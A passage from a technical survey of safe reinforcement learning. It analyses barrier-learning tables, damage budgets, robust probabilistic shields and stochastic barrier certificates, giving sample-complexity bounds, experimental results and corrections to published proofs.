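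An arm whose damage probability is 5% or less has a probability of at most α of ever being discarded. For an arm at exactly 5%, this is because each record that reaches the threshold is at least 1/α times as likely at 10% as at 5%. The probabilities of these records add up to at most 1 at 10%, so they add up to at most α at 5%.

The agent eventually discards every unsafe arm, because the score of such an arm rises on average. Just above the 10% limit, the average rise per pull is

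0.1 · ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.95) ≈ 0.0207.

Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of pulls by 1 + ln(1/α)/0.0207. This is slightly too low, because their proof treats the last pull as an average one. Only a damaging pull can raise the score, so the last pull always adds 0.693 and can take the score up to 0.693 past the threshold. The table gives the published bound and a corrected one.

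| Tolerance α | Threshold ln(1/α) | Published bound on pulls | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 146 | 179 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 224 | 257 |

These figures are for the unsafe arms that are hardest to detect. An arm that causes damage 20% of the time lasts at most about 39 pulls on average at α = 0.05.

The test has no guarantee for arms with a damage probability between 5% and 10%. The score rises on average whenever that probability is above about 7.2%, so the agent eventually discards an arm at 8%, even though it is within the limit. A smaller slack narrows this range but makes the test slower. With ε = 0.01, the corrected bound at α = 0.05 grows from 179 pulls to about 5,200.

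Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 arms with damage probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 20%. A larger α reduced exposure, but the agent also discarded more safe arms.

### A table that marks unsafe pairs

In an environment with states, an action can be unsafe without causing damage itself. Castellano and colleagues assume that after each step the agent receives a damage signal D, which is 1 if the step caused damage and 0 if it didn't. They then define the barrier action-value

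B*(s, a) = max over policies of E[log(1 − D₁) + log(1 − D₂) + …],

where the agent starts in state s with action a and follows the policy afterwards. A harmless step contributes log 1 = 0, and a damaging one contributes log 0 = −∞. If damage has any chance of occurring, the whole expectation is −∞. So B* is 0 if some policy avoids damage with certainty after the pair, and −∞ if none does. These are the safe and unsafe pairs of the strict definition.

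B* satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a pair to the values at the next state s':

B*(s, a) = E[log(1 − D) + max over a' of B*(s', a')].

This is the elimination rule of the safety game, but there the computer could look up the possible next states. The learner has to rely on the transitions it observes. It sets B to 0 for every pair, and after each transition to s' with damage signal d it makes the update

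B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a' of B(s', a').

Every term is 0 or −∞, so an entry either stays at 0 or drops to −∞ for good.

For the car, accelerating at (4, 2) leads to (1, 3) without damage. The first time this happens, the table doesn't change. All three actions at (1, 3) crash the car, and each crash sets that action's entry to −∞. Once all three entries are −∞, the next acceleration at (4, 2) marks that pair too. Finding this unsafe pair therefore takes at least three crashes and one further unsafe acceleration.

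*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) presents an early version of the method and explains why a table of zeros and infinities is enough. Under a given policy, a pair is safe exactly when the probability of ever suffering damage is zero. The learner only has to find out whether that probability is zero, which is easier than estimating it.

### How long the search takes

In the version that Castellano and colleagues analyse, the learner repeatedly picks a random pair among those not yet marked, observes one transition from it and updates the table. Let T be the number of transitions until the table equals B*. They prove that

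E[T] ≤ (L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1).

- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so the table has |S||A| entries.
- ρ is a lower bound on every transition probability that isn't zero. The smaller it is, the longer a rare but dangerous outcome can stay hidden.
- L is the lag, which measures how many steps can pass between an unsafe action and the damage.

Two details need correcting. First, the logarithm must be base 2, because the proof uses an inequality that fails for natural logarithms. Second, ρ must bound the probability of each combination of next state and damage signal. Otherwise an action could always lead to the same next state, giving ρ = 1, and still cause damage once in a million tries. A companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), states the condition on ρ this way.

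The proof compares the learner with a slower one that works in stages. In the first stage, the slower learner marks pairs only in states where every action can cause damage immediately. In the second stage, it marks pairs only in states where every action can cause damage immediately or lead to a first-stage state, and so on. The lag L is the number of stages needed to cover all irrecoverable states. One more stage covers the unsafe actions in viable states, for a total of L + 1 stages.

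Within a stage, every unsafe pair behaves like an unsafe arm. Each time the learner tries it, it has a probability of at least ρ of causing damage or leading to a state already marked. If k unsafe pairs remain in the stage, a random draw marks one of them with probability at least kρ/(|S||A|), so the expected wait is at most |S||A|/(kρ). Over all k, these waits add up to at most (|S||A|/ρ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and the sum in brackets is at most log₂(|S||A| + 1). Multiplying by the number of stages gives the bound. Given the same observations, the real learner has marked every pair that the slower one has, so the bound holds for the real learner too.

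Suppose the car has a top speed of 4 and between 0 and 20 free cells. This gives 105 states and 315 pairs. Nothing is random, so ρ = 1. The lag is 3. For example, a car at (5, 4) can brake to (2, 3) and then to (0, 2) before it crashes. The bound is 4 × 315 × log₂ 316, or about 10,500 transitions.

Of the 315 pairs, 60 are unsafe, and 30 of those crash the car immediately. The learner has to take each unsafe pair at least once, so its exposure is at least 60. It crashes exactly 30 times, because after each crash it marks the pair responsible as unsafe and doesn't take it again. In general, exposure can't exceed the number of transitions, so the bound on E[T] also limits the expected exposure. That limit is finite but can be large. A learner that has to crash 30 times can't be used when one crash would destroy the only robot.

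Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose. Part of the cost comes from the learner using each transition once and then throwing it away, so an acceleration at (4, 2) is wasted if it comes before the crashes at (1, 3). The companion paper avoids this by recording which outcomes have occurred for each pair and running the elimination on the record afterwards. The result is correct once every possible outcome has occurred at least once. With probability 1 − δ, this takes at most

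(1/ρ) · ln(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each pair, rounded up, and the lag drops out. For the car, one sample of each of the 315 pairs is enough. When outcomes are random, however, this method keeps sampling unsafe pairs after they have caused damage, whereas the barrier-learner drops them.

Castellano and colleagues also compare the search with learning a nearly optimal policy, which takes on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where γ is the discount factor and ε the acceptable loss of reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is 100 million samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning the barrier takes (L + 1)/ρ samples per pair, which is 1,100 for L = 10 and ρ = 0.01. Finding the unsafe pairs therefore takes far fewer samples, unless some dangerous outcome is extremely rare.

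### Misses for a limited time, false alarms never

The barrier-learner presumes a state-action pair is safe until it observes the pair causing damage or leading to a state whose actions it has already marked, all of them, as unsafe. The first mark can only follow real damage, and by induction every later mark is also correct. The learner therefore never marks a safe pair as unsafe, but it misses unsafe pairs until marks propagate back to them from observed damage.

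Unlike a shield computed from a cautious abstraction, which blocks some safe actions, the barrier-learner allows some unsafe ones. It is therefore a poor choice for the first hours of operating a machine that must not fail.

The learner also receives no signal that the search is over. A table that hasn't changed for a long time may still lack one rare outcome. Castellano and colleagues prove that multiplying their bound by 1 + ln(1/δ) gives a number of transitions after which the table is complete with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer needs to know ρ and an upper limit on L to calculate this number. The number of states is always a valid limit on L, but a very loose one. For the car, whose table has 315 entries, using that limit with δ = 0.01 gives about 1.6 million transitions.

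### When the assumptions fail

If the damage sensor misses half of all damaging events, the search takes longer but still finishes. If it never registers some kind of damage, the learner never marks the pairs that cause it. False alarms do more harm because marks are permanent. If the sensor wrongly reports damage even once in 10,000 steps, the learner will eventually mark every pair, including the safe ones, because it keeps sampling those it hasn't marked. The sequential test could allow for a known rate of false alarms, but Castellano and colleagues prove its guarantees only for bandits.

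A simulator can start from any state and so sample any state-action pair, but a physical robot has to drive to a state before it can try an action there. If a state can be reached only by ten particular actions in a row, and the robot picks each action at random from eight, it gets there once in about a billion attempts. The bound doesn't include such delays. The robot may stay unharmed because it never goes near the danger, but a later policy with a different goal could take it straight there.

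Positions and speeds are continuous, so a table of unsafe pairs needs a grid. The usual alternative is a neural network. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for continuous states and deterministic dynamics, the Bellman equation has many solutions. One marks every pair unsafe, which is consistent because every pair then leads to a state with no safe action. Each of the others marks as safe a set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing. A table that starts at 0 marks a pair unsafe only when the evidence supports it, so it can't reach the solution that marks every pair unsafe if any pair is safe. Training a network also changes its output for states the agent hasn't visited, so the researchers include pairs known in advance to be safe in the training, which helps keep the network from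 marking every pair unsafe.

**A lower bound on probabilities.** No number of harmless trials proves that a pair is safe if dangerous outcomes can be arbitrarily rare. A pair with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage on each try has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 tries. A better algorithm can't avoid this problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy for every safety rule unless the number of samples can depend on the transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves a similar result that holds even if the learner can sample any pair.

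A tiny change in a probability can turn a perfectly safe policy into one that is certain to crash. If an action always leaves the agent where it is, the agent can safely repeat it forever. But if the action causes a crash once in N tries on average, an agent that repeats it forever is certain to crash. When N is large enough, a learner whose number of samples was fixed in advance can't tell these cases apart.

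These results don't contradict the bound on E[T], because that bound grows as ρ shrinks. Assumptions of this sort are common in the field. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier methods with guarantees for rules of this kind. Those methods rely on a minimum probability, the ability to sample any pair, or knowledge of which transitions are possible. The second impossibility result doesn't apply to rules that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "no crash in the next 100 steps", which remain learnable without a lower bound.

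### Learning a task behind the barrier

The barrier update doesn't use the reward, so the learner can combine it with an ordinary learning algorithm. Castellano and colleagues justify this with a separation principle. If rewards are bounded and discounted and damage is never allowed, a policy's value is its ordinary reward value plus its barrier value. The barrier value is 0 for a safe policy and −∞ for an unsafe one, so no amount of reward can make up for a risk of damage.

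They apply this to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table Q(s, a) of estimated future reward. After a transition with reward r, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η (r + γ · max over a' of Q(s', a')),

where η is a step size. The modified version then adds B(s, a) to the result, which sets the value of every marked pair to −∞. With suitably shrinking step sizes and the ability to sample any pair, the table converges with probability 1 to the best values achievable without damage.

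An agent that learns from reward alone can fail to recognize dangerous states. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that an agent without safety information in a small grid world gave all states uniformly low values, so it could not tell risky states from less risky ones.

Castellano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot chooses a new heading every half second, and touching the obstacle or a wall counts as damage. A grid of 21 × 21 positions and 8 headings gives 3,528 states, so with 8 actions the table has 28,224 entries. The theorem's bound for this table is about 417,000 × (L + 1)/ρ transitions, but it doesn't strictly apply because the theorem assumes that state-action pairs can be drawn at will, and the robot learned in continuous episodes.

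The robot first spent two million episodes learning only the barrier. Each episode began in a random state and ended at the first damage or after 100 steps, and the robot chose at random among the actions it still presumed safe. The researchers then gave it the task of driving from one corner of the room to a target near another. They compared it with a standard Q-learning agent that had no barrier and lost 100 points for each collision, testing both on 100 runs at several stages of training.

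| Episodes of task training | Runs reaching the goal, with barrier | Runs reaching the goal, without barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| 50,000 | 100 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

The agent with the barrier also usually took fewer steps. But it had already trained for two million episodes, 40 times as many as the longer task training. The experiment therefore shows that a finished barrier speeds up learning a task, not that learning both takes less experience than learning the task alone. Learning the barrier first would be most useful if the robot had many tasks in the same room. The agent with the barrier also stayed further from the obstacle, perhaps because one collision from any part of a grid cell marks the whole cell.

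Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and learn safety and reward together. Their method scores how safe the agent's current policy is and caps the value the agent can expect from reward at that score, so a dangerous plan gets a low value even if its reward is high. The method needs a graded measure of the distance to failure, whereas the barrier-learner needs only a yes-or-no signal. They prove that learning converges for finite tables if the safety scores adapt faster than the combined values. In tests with neural networks, violations after training were close to zero. The proof covers only the final result of learning, so unlike the barrier-learner's bound, it doesn't limit exposure to failure during training.

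### A budget for damage

Some damage, such as scrapes on a warehouse robot, is tolerable in small amounts. The companion paper lets the designer set a budget of Δ units of damage that no run may exceed.

A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, can't make good use of a damage budget. In one example, the agent can repeatedly go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. With a budget of 5, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. But going left doesn't change the state, so a memoryless policy that ever goes left could do so a sixth time. The only memoryless policy that always stays within the budget goes right immediately and earns nothing.

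Under a cap of 5 on expected damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. It causes 5 units of damage on average, but 6 or more in about a third of runs ((5/6)⁶).

Making the remaining budget part of the state solves this. Damage lowers the budget by 1, and the learner counts a step as a failure only if it takes the budget below 0. This reduces the problem to the zero-damage one, so the barrier-learner and its bound apply. However, the learner needs a separate copy of the table for every budget from 0 to Δ.

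The copies turn out to be unnecessary, because a pair that is safe with some budget is also safe with a larger one. A single number per pair is enough, namely the smallest budget k*(s, a) with which the pair is safe. It satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over possible s' of [damage(s, a, s') + min over a' of k*(s', a')],

where damage(s, a, s') is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 if it can't. For example, a robot can take a short route through two doorways that it might scrape, or a long route that is always harmless. Going through the second doorway needs a budget of 1, and going through the first needs 2. With a budget of 1 left, the robot has to take the long route, however unlikely a scrape is.

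To compute k*, the learner sets every entry to 0 and applies the equation repeatedly. The equation has more than one solution, since adding the same constant to every entry of a solution gives another, and starting from 0 leads to the smallest. The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the number of samples given earlier for recording them is enough. For a table the size of the robot's, with ρ = 0.1 and 99% confidence, that is 238 samples per pair.

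Later work uses the same idea with softer limits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds a budget to the state for agents that learn from recorded data, and works out which combinations of state and budget are feasible. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) tracks the accumulated violation in the state and penalises further violations by a bounded amount. Using this method, it proves that the total violation over T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but the total has no fixed limit like Δ.

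Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, allow a run to exceed its budget with probability at most δ. They also track the remaining budget, but the learner must now estimate the probabilities of outcomes, not just see which ones occur. For each pair, it computes a cautious upper estimate of the risk that holds for all candidate policies at once. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, guaranteeing safety takes |S||A|/((1 − γ)m²) samples, where m is a safety margin. The learner's reward is then close to that of the best policy whose risk is at least m below the limit.

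With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, this is a million samples per pair. Under the zero-risk rule, recording every outcome whose probability is at least 0.01 takes about 100 samples per pair on the same rough scale. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Their method also assumes a planner that can find the best policy within the estimated limits, and they don't claim that such a planner would be fast.

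## Shields and barriers built on an estimated model

The barrier-learner assumes that a state-action pair is safe until it leads to damage. A designer with recorded data can instead block each pair until the data show that its risk is acceptable. The safety guarantees of such methods hold only with high probability, because any dataset can be unrepresentative by chance.

### How many clean trials a pair needs

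Suppose an agent has tried a pair n times without a crash. If each try crashes with probability p, independently of the others, such a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the crash probability is the value of p at which this falls to 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean trials n | 95% upper bound on crash probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
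| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a shield accepts a pair only when this bound is at most 1%, the pair needs 299 trials without a crash. The shield therefore rejects even a pair that can never crash for its first 298 trials, because it has too little data. A pair that crashes 0.5% of the time is also within the limit, but it has a 78% chance of crashing at least once in 299 trials, and after one crash it needs 473 trials in total. In return for these false alarms, a pair whose risk is above 1% has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a crash.

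If each pair has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of pairs in the table. To be 95% confident about all 315 pairs in a table the size of the car's, the designer can divide the 5% equally among them, which raises the requirement to 871 clean trials per pair.

### Interval models

An action can make a later crash unavoidable, so a state-action pair's own crash rate isn't enough to tell whether the pair is safe. Robust shields therefore estimate the probability of every transition and build an interval model, which gives each probability a lower and an upper bound.

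The computer evaluates each action using the probabilities within these bounds that make failure most likely.

| Outcome | Risk of failure from there | Bounds on its probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 100% | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exposed cell | 20% | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sheltered cell | 0% | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |

The opponent gives each outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first. The worst-case risk is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 16%. Repeating this calculation over all states gives the worst-case risk of every state-action pair, much as a model checker computes exact risks when the probabilities are known.

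If the true probabilities all lie within their intervals, the real environment is one of the opponent's options, so no policy can be riskier in reality than in the worst case. If the intervals all contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the shield's guarantee holds with the same confidence. This confidence is separate from the risk limit, which might allow each run a 1% chance of becoming unsafe. The 95% describes how often a dataset produces intervals that contain all the true probabilities. If a dataset's intervals miss one, the real risk could exceed the limit for as long as the shield is in use.

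The choice of interval also affects false alarms. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact distribution of the counts, gives an upper bound below 1% after 368 clean trials (more than 299 because the 5% chance of error is now split between both ends of the interval). Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, ±√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance of error. Its width doesn't depend on the observed rate, so it needs 18,445 clean trials to reach the same bound.

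### A shield from a fixed log

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a shield for offline learning, where the agent learns from a log of an existing policy's behavior and can't try actions itself. The designer must know which transitions are possible and which states are failures or goals, but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The method puts Hoeffding intervals around the estimated probabilities and allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent still has a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a goal without failing first.

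Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every allowed action also meets this standard in the real environment, provided that every state has at least one such action. If a state has none, the program allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

Like the earlier shields with a fixed limit for each action, Galesloot and colleagues' shield doesn't account for past risk, so the theorem doesn't bound the risk of a whole run.

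They added the shield to two offline algorithms that try to improve on the logged policy. One of them copies the logged policy wherever data are scarce, which is dangerous if that policy was unsafe, so they shielded the logged policy too. They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks with between 26 and about 118,000 states, using 90% confidence intervals. With small datasets, the shielded versions earned more reward on average and in the worst 1% of runs. On the largest task, a version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

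The evidence on safety is indirect because it comes from average reward. Failures in these tasks earn negative reward and everything else earns zero or more, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes fail, but one with a positive average may also fail. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded policies almost never had a negative average. With little data, however, they avoided the holes but false alarms kept them from ever reaching the goal.

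More data also made the shield worse in some tasks, where the reward of the shielded logged policy fell as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen θ to work well with wide intervals, and as the intervals narrowed, the same θ allowed riskier actions.

### A shield that limits the whole run

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the total risk by giving the agent a failure budget, which starts at the tolerated probability p. At each step, the agent proposes an action, or a random mix of actions, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. This budget can't be lower than the smallest worst-case risk achievable from that state, so a failure state needs a budget of 1. The shield accepts the proposal if the worst-case average of the next budgets is no higher than the current budget.

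The average budget therefore never rises above p. Every run that fails ends with a budget of 1, so at most a fraction p of runs can fail.

In the earlier example with a coin flip and two rooms, the budget is 0.5. The agent can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, which permits the risky action only in the room assigned 1, but it can't assign 1 to both. Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed action. Here the agent also declares in advance how it will divide the risk, which gives the shield the missing information about the other room. If the worst-case risks are exact, the shield then allows every policy that is safe throughout the interval model.

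Their soundness theorem shows that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield fails in the real environment with probability at most p.

Intervals that are too wide make the agent give up good policies, and a second theorem bounds the resulting loss of reward. Let e, the model error, be the largest difference between the true probability of any set of next states and a probability that the intervals allow for that set. Let H be an upper bound on the expected number of steps until a run has either failed or become permanently safe. Under the worst-case probabilities, the best safe policy's chance of failure could be up to eH higher than it really is, which may put it over the allowed limit.

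The agent can make up for this by following a safer policy in some runs. If the safer policy stays below the limit by a margin κ even in the worst case, it has to replace the best one in a fraction r of runs, where (1 − r)eH = rκ. This gives

r = eH/(κ + eH).

The loss of reward is at most 2Rr plus a term that is zero when the worst-case risks are computed exactly. Here R is the largest possible absolute value of the total reward. With H = 20 steps and κ = 0.05, the fraction depends on the model error as follows.

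| Model error e | Runs given to the safer policy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 4% |

The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so each row requires about 100 times as much data as the one above it. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For a model with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the paper's general formula for H gives 100 billion steps, and the bound on the loss is then close to 2R, which is uninformative. For discounted rewards, a version of the theorem avoids H by comparing the models over a limited number of steps.

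Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact. They used six tasks based on media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair, and set the overall confidence at 95%. The shield that treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shield met the limit whenever it could be built, and its reward approached that of a shield built from the true model as the number of samples grew. With too few samples, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the worst-case risk at the start already exceeded the limit, so no shield existed.

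Each evaluation used 15 episodes. Even if all 15 are safe, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 18%, so a single evaluation can't confirm the 1% and 5% limits used in two of the tasks, and the evidence for those limits comes from the mathematical proof.

The proof requires either a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities, such as the barrier-learner's ρ. The method also samples every state-action pair in a simulator, including the dangerous ones, before the shield exists. The streaming task has 1,040 states and two actions, so taking 20,000 samples per pair produces about 42 million transitions.

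### False alarms that block their own correction

Without a simulator, the agent has to collect the data itself. If the shield blocks a state-action pair until it has been tried 299 times without a safety violation, the agent can never run those trials, and a safe pair stays blocked permanently.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that starts with a list of possible transitions and recomputes its shield as data come in. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. Allowing the action lets the agent collect data about it but gives up the safety guarantee, since the true risk may be 30%. A designer therefore has to accept some risk during learning or get the data from another source.

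### Barriers for random dynamics

Interval models need a finite list of states. For continuous states, a barrier can limit the risk instead, but the barrier certificate described earlier demands that h never become negative, which random disturbances of any size make impossible. The stochastic version uses a risk function B, which is high where h would be low and only has to behave well on average. For a fixed policy, B must meet these conditions:

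1. B(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. B(s) ≥ ν in every failure state, for some level ν > 0.
3. From every state s, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(s) + c, for some c ≥ 0.

Suppose first that c = 0, so B never rises on average, and that each run stops when it fails or after T steps. The average final value of B is then at most its starting value, B(s₀). B is at least ν at the end of runs that fail and at least 0 at the end of the others, so its average final value is also at least ν times the probability of failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most B(s₀)/ν.

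If c is positive, each step can add up to c to the average, so after T steps it is at most B(s₀) + cT. This gives the bound that Harold Kushner published in 1967:

P(failure within T steps) ≤ (B(s₀) + cT)/ν.

For example, suppose a robot d cells from a ledge moves one cell away with probability 3/4 and one cell closer with probability 1/4 at each step. The barrier B = 3⁻ᵈ equals 1 at the ledge, so ν = 1. Its expected next value is ¼ · 3⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ + ¾ · 3⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ = 3⁻ᵈ, so c = 0. A robot that starts four cells away therefore falls with probability at most 3⁻⁴ = 1/81, or about 1.2%, however long it walks.

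Suppose that the true probability of moving closer is 26%. The expected next value of B is then about 2.7% higher than the current one. This increase is largest one cell from the ledge, where it is about 0.0089, so c = 0.0089. The bound rises from 1.2% to 90% over 100 steps, and over 1,000 steps it exceeds 1 and gives no information. The robot's actual risk has barely changed, since using (0.26/0.74)ᵈ as the risk function gives c = 0 again and a bound of 1.5%. A small error in each step can therefore make the guarantee useless for a policy that is still quite safe.

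### Kernel-based safe exploration

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn such a function during training, without a model. A kernel is a measure of similarity between points, here one that falls off with distance like a bell curve. The method works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and take a sample of 500 to 2,000 recorded transitions.
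2. Label each sampled state 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is unsafe, and fit B to the labels as a weighted sum of bell curves centred on the samples.
3. Estimate the expected next value of B for any pair by a weighted average over the recorded transitions, in which similar pairs count more.
4. Add an error term to this estimate and compute c.
5. Continue training. When the state is unsafe, fit a simple linear model to the last 500 transitions and take the action closest to the policy's choice that the model predicts will bring B down to ν or less.
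6. Update the error term after every episode and refit B every 10,000 steps (50,000 for the largest task).

Step 5 acts only once the robot is in an unsafe state, so it helps the robot recover but doesn't prevent the first violation. Robots can often recover from the unsafe states in these tasks, such as a walking robot's body being too low.

Majumdar and colleagues compared their method with four versions of a standard approach that penalises unsafe states and adjusts the penalty during training. The costs in the table are averages per test episode.

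| Task | Training steps | Violations in training | Reported safety probability | Test cost | Lowest cost of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 | 7.6 |
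| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 | 0 |

The method did best on Walker and Ant. On Ant it earned a reward of 5,820, against 1,404 for the best alternative. On the pendulum it had the lowest reward of the five methods, and at least one other method had a lower cost. On the mountain car, the methods with zero cost earned almost no reward. All the test averages are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with five test episodes per policy. That would be too few to learn much about rare failures.

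The reported safety probabilities, which are meant to be proven lower bounds, don't seem to follow from the theorems. With 2,000 samples and the paper's constants, the error term in step 4 is at least 0.09ν. B must be small at the start of a run, so it can't fall far enough to offset this error, and c should be several hundredths of ν. But a safety probability of 0.958 over Hopper's 1,000 steps requires c to be below 0.00005ν. The gap is probably there because the published formula for c takes the minimum over all states, while condition 3 must hold in every state and so needs the maximum. The formula for the error term also appears to use a base-10 logarithm where the theorem needs a natural one, which raises the chance of a wrong error term from the stated 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 150.

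A further gap between the theorems is that the data-based one requires only that some action in each state satisfy condition 3, while Kushner's bound requires the policy's own actions to satisfy it. The probabilities in the table are therefore better read as scores than as guarantees, though the test results don't depend on them.

### Growing a certified set in stages

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) enlarge a small set of states known to be safe. They look for a set from which some policy keeps the agent inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

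The main assumption is that the environment is a linear Markov decision process. The designer knows d features of each state-action pair, φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a), and every transition probability is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The expected value of any function of the next state is then also a weighted sum of these features, so linear regression can estimate it by fitting d weights. Data on one pair therefore improve the estimates for others, including pairs the agent has never tried. The method subtracts from each estimate a margin that is larger for pairs unlike those in the data.

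With these cautious estimates, the algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set and removes those from which the agent can't be shown to stay within the remaining set. It repeats this until no more states are removed, as in the safety game. The resulting set is only a candidate, because the guarantee holds for a set chosen before looking at the data. A search through many sets may find one that looks safe only because of lucky samples.

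Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use two datasets at each stage:

1. The agent learns behind the current shield, and these runs supply the data for finding a larger candidate set.
2. Independent runs supply fresh data, which the method uses once, to check the candidate.
3. If the candidate passes and contains the current set, it becomes the new shield. Otherwise the old shield stays.

A candidate without the required property passes the check with probability at most 1 − η, where η is the chosen confidence. These chances add up, so ten stages at 99% confidence leave up to a 10% chance that at least one accepted set is wrong. The independent runs must also follow a policy that is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the current shield, so the newest shield can't protect the runs that check its replacement.

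The researchers tested the shield on a version of mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They ran two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield.

| Algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step, unshielded | Shielded | Runs reaching the goal, unshielded | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
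| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Safety clearly improved, but with no unsafe runs out of 30, the upper bound on the chance of an unsafe run is still 9.5%. The changes in how often the agent reached the goal are small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't test the certificate, because the certificate's main assumption, linearity, is false for this car. The car's motion has no randomness, so each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state, and there are infinitely many possible next states. Weighted sums of the 108 features used here can represent at most 108 distinct next states when each is certain. The researchers also set the safety margin with a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from a confidence level. They describe linearity as a practical compromise, and the results suggest that the shield can work when linearity holds only approximately.

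### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Assumed in advance | Source of data | What the theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galesloot and colleagues | Finite states, list of possible transitions | Log of an existing policy | Risk after each action, if the agent then acts as safely as possible |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Finite safety model, possible transitions or a minimum probability | Simulator that can sample every pair | Risk of the whole run, for every policy behind the shield |
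| Majumdar and colleagues | Smooth dynamics that suit the kernel, independent samples | The agent's own exploration | Risk of the final policy over T steps, if c holds in every state |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Exact linear structure with known features, a safe starting set | Shielded runs plus independent runs | Risk of leaving the set within N steps under a suitable policy |

The assumptions for finite models are the easiest to check. An engineer can often list which transitions are possible, but can rarely confirm that a robot's dynamics are exactly linear in chosen features or fit a given kernel. However, finite models require more data because each state-action pair needs its own samples, while the kernel and linear methods reuse samples across similar pairs.

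Independent samples are also hard to obtain. Majumdar and colleagues draw theirs at random from the stored training history, but random selection doesn't make samples from a few long runs independent.

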